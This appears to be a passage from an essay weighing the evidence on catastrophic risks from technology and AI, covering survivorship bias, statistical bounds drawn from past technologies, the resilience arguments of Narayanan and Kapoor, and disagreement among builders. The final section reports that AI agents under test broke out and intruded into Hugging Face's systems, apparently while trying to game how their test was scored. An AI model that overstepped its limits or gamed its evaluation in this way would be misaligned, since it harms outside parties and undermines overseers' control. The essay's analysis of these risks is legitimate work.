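According to Thomas, the two effects cancel out exactly. Let *p* be the chance of an eruption in each period and *q* the chance of surviving one. The probability of a particular history with *k* eruptions in *n* periods, all of which life survives, is:

*pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ*

An observer estimates *p* by comparing how probable this history would be under different values of *p*. The last term is the same for every value of *p*, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The remaining terms are the ordinary formula for a biased coin, so the best guess for *p* is the share of periods in which an eruption occurred. Thomas also imagines a Martian who would have been alive whatever happened on Earth. She has the same evidence about our volcanoes as we do, so she should reach the same estimate.

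Thomas expects people to dispute one step of his argument, about what someone can infer from being one observer and not another. But his basic point is persuasive, because it only requires using all the evidence. He thinks Tegmark and Bostrom's objection to the safety argument for colliders fails for the same reason. Survivors' bias is therefore a weak reply to the argument from past panics, because humanity's survival so far counts as evidence, just as it would if a Martian had watched it.

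### What fifty harmless technologies can show

Even so, the record is much too short to show that the risk is low. Suppose people have introduced 50 major technologies, each with the same unknown chance *p* of destroying civilisation. The probability that all 50 turn out not to is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. If *p* is 1%, that probability is 61%, and if *p* is 2%, it is 36%, so a clean record would be no surprise in either case. The probability falls to 5% only when:

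*(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05*

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058*

With 95% confidence, then, the record rules out only risks above about 6% per technology. Like the limits in the collider reports, this figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of the risk. Someone who initially considered every value of *p* equally likely would now expect a risk of about 2%.

A longer list lowers the ceiling on the risk slowly. Alexander's hundred inventions bring it down to about 3%, and it would take about 3,000 to reach 0.1%. A longer list also makes the comparison worse, because most inventions could never have destroyed civilisation, and the safety of a bicycle is not evidence about the safety of nuclear weapons. If only five technologies could conceivably have ended civilisation, a list limited to those gives a ceiling of 45%.

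The physicists who dismissed the fear of igniting the atmosphere relied on a calculation about nitrogen, not on a record like this one. The calculation would have been just as good if theirs had been the first dangerous technology in history.

### Learning from mistakes

Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer governments to prepare for harm from AI instead of restricting the technology. They call this *resilience*, the capacity to withstand damage and adapt to it. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute draws on the history of the internet. Computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites offline. The response was better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, and nobody had to restrict access to computers.

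Narayanan and Kapoor also describe governments overreacting. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The US government also tried to restrict encryption software, which later made online banking possible. They fear a repeat with AI. Freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would have to license new models, restrict what researchers can publish, and keep tightening the rules as the technology spread.

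These are good examples of learning from mistakes, and the harm in all of them was limited. Engineers were still there to study each worm afterward. Suppose society tries ten technologies, each with an even chance of turning out badly. If it can abandon the failures, it ends up with about five useful technologies and knows more than before. If every failure is fatal, it has about one chance in a thousand of surviving all ten.

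Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that society can build resilience before a first disaster. Someone who gets instructions for a biological weapon from an AI model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders, and governments can track dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not the attacker used AI. This is their best answer, and it is convincing for attacks that depend on physical steps people can monitor. But they admit that governments have done little of this work, so the harm may not be bounded yet.

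The answer is less convincing for an AI system that acts on its own and looks for ways around the defences. Narayanan and Kapoor's main disagreement with people who fear extinction is that they don't expect such a system to escape human control. The history of electricity can't resolve this, because power stations don't act on their own to avoid being switched off.

### The builders disagree

In 2026 many of the people building AI are giving the warnings, so trusting builders because they have often been right when outsiders panicked would not necessarily mean dismissing those warnings. More than 1,200 AI builders backed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked for ways to slow AI down. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating the speed of development.

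Other builders disagree. A few days after Amodei's essay, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and noted that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. Yann LeCun rejects the idea that today's methods are leading to anything so dangerous, arguing that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence.

LeCun's dismissal is the more useful of the two because he names the step where the feared process would fail, as the physicists did with the atmosphere. If he is right, a catastrophe that requires human-level AI will not come from bigger versions of current models. But someone might reach human-level AI by another route, and LeCun himself is looking for one. A system might also do great damage without matching people at everything. Zuckerberg's remark contains no comparable argument, and he would lose money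 if the industry slowed down.

A builder's warning is most credible when it goes against the builder's own interests, and the workers' warnings do so more clearly than Amodei's. Many of the workers presumably own shares that would lose value if development slowed. Anthropic, however, might benefit from an agreement that holds its competitors back, and its warnings about Mythos also advertised the model.

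Earlier alarms from builders did not come true either. Teller asked whether a bomb would ignite the air, Berg feared an epidemic, and OpenAI expected people to misuse GPT-2. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, but they show that builders can raise false alarms. In the first two cases, though, other scientists then found specific evidence against the danger. OpenAI could release GPT-2 and see what happened because the worst plausible result was a lot of spam. Nobody has yet found evidence that settles whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and it would be reckless to rely on trial and error to find out.

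### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses this attack and two that came to light later, one in May involving the software distributor RubyGems and one in June involving an Australian government health portal.

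The Hugging Face attack shows that agents can do serious damage without being asked to, and that a leading company's precautions can fail to contain them. Hugging Face announced the attack several days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. The attack weakens the claim that people can keep control of AI without any technical breakthrough, at least for the methods OpenAI was using. It is also the kind of early trouble to expect if the larger warning is right, so critics can no longer say that the people giving that warning predict nothing anyone could check.

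But the attack does not show that AI systems want power or could take it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored. People noticed the break-in, traced it and stopped it, so the harm was limited. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call it the sort of failure engineers learn from.

The better description depends on what the builders do next. NASA's managers were reassured when space shuttles landed safely with eroded seals, even though the seals were never supposed to erode. OpenAI's agents also did something they were never supposed to do when they left their test.

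The public may not hear about every such case. The Institute for Law & AI warns that Europe's duty to report serious AI incidents has important limits, and that similar events could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law according to its purpose. If so, a year with few reports would be weak evidence that the agents were under control.
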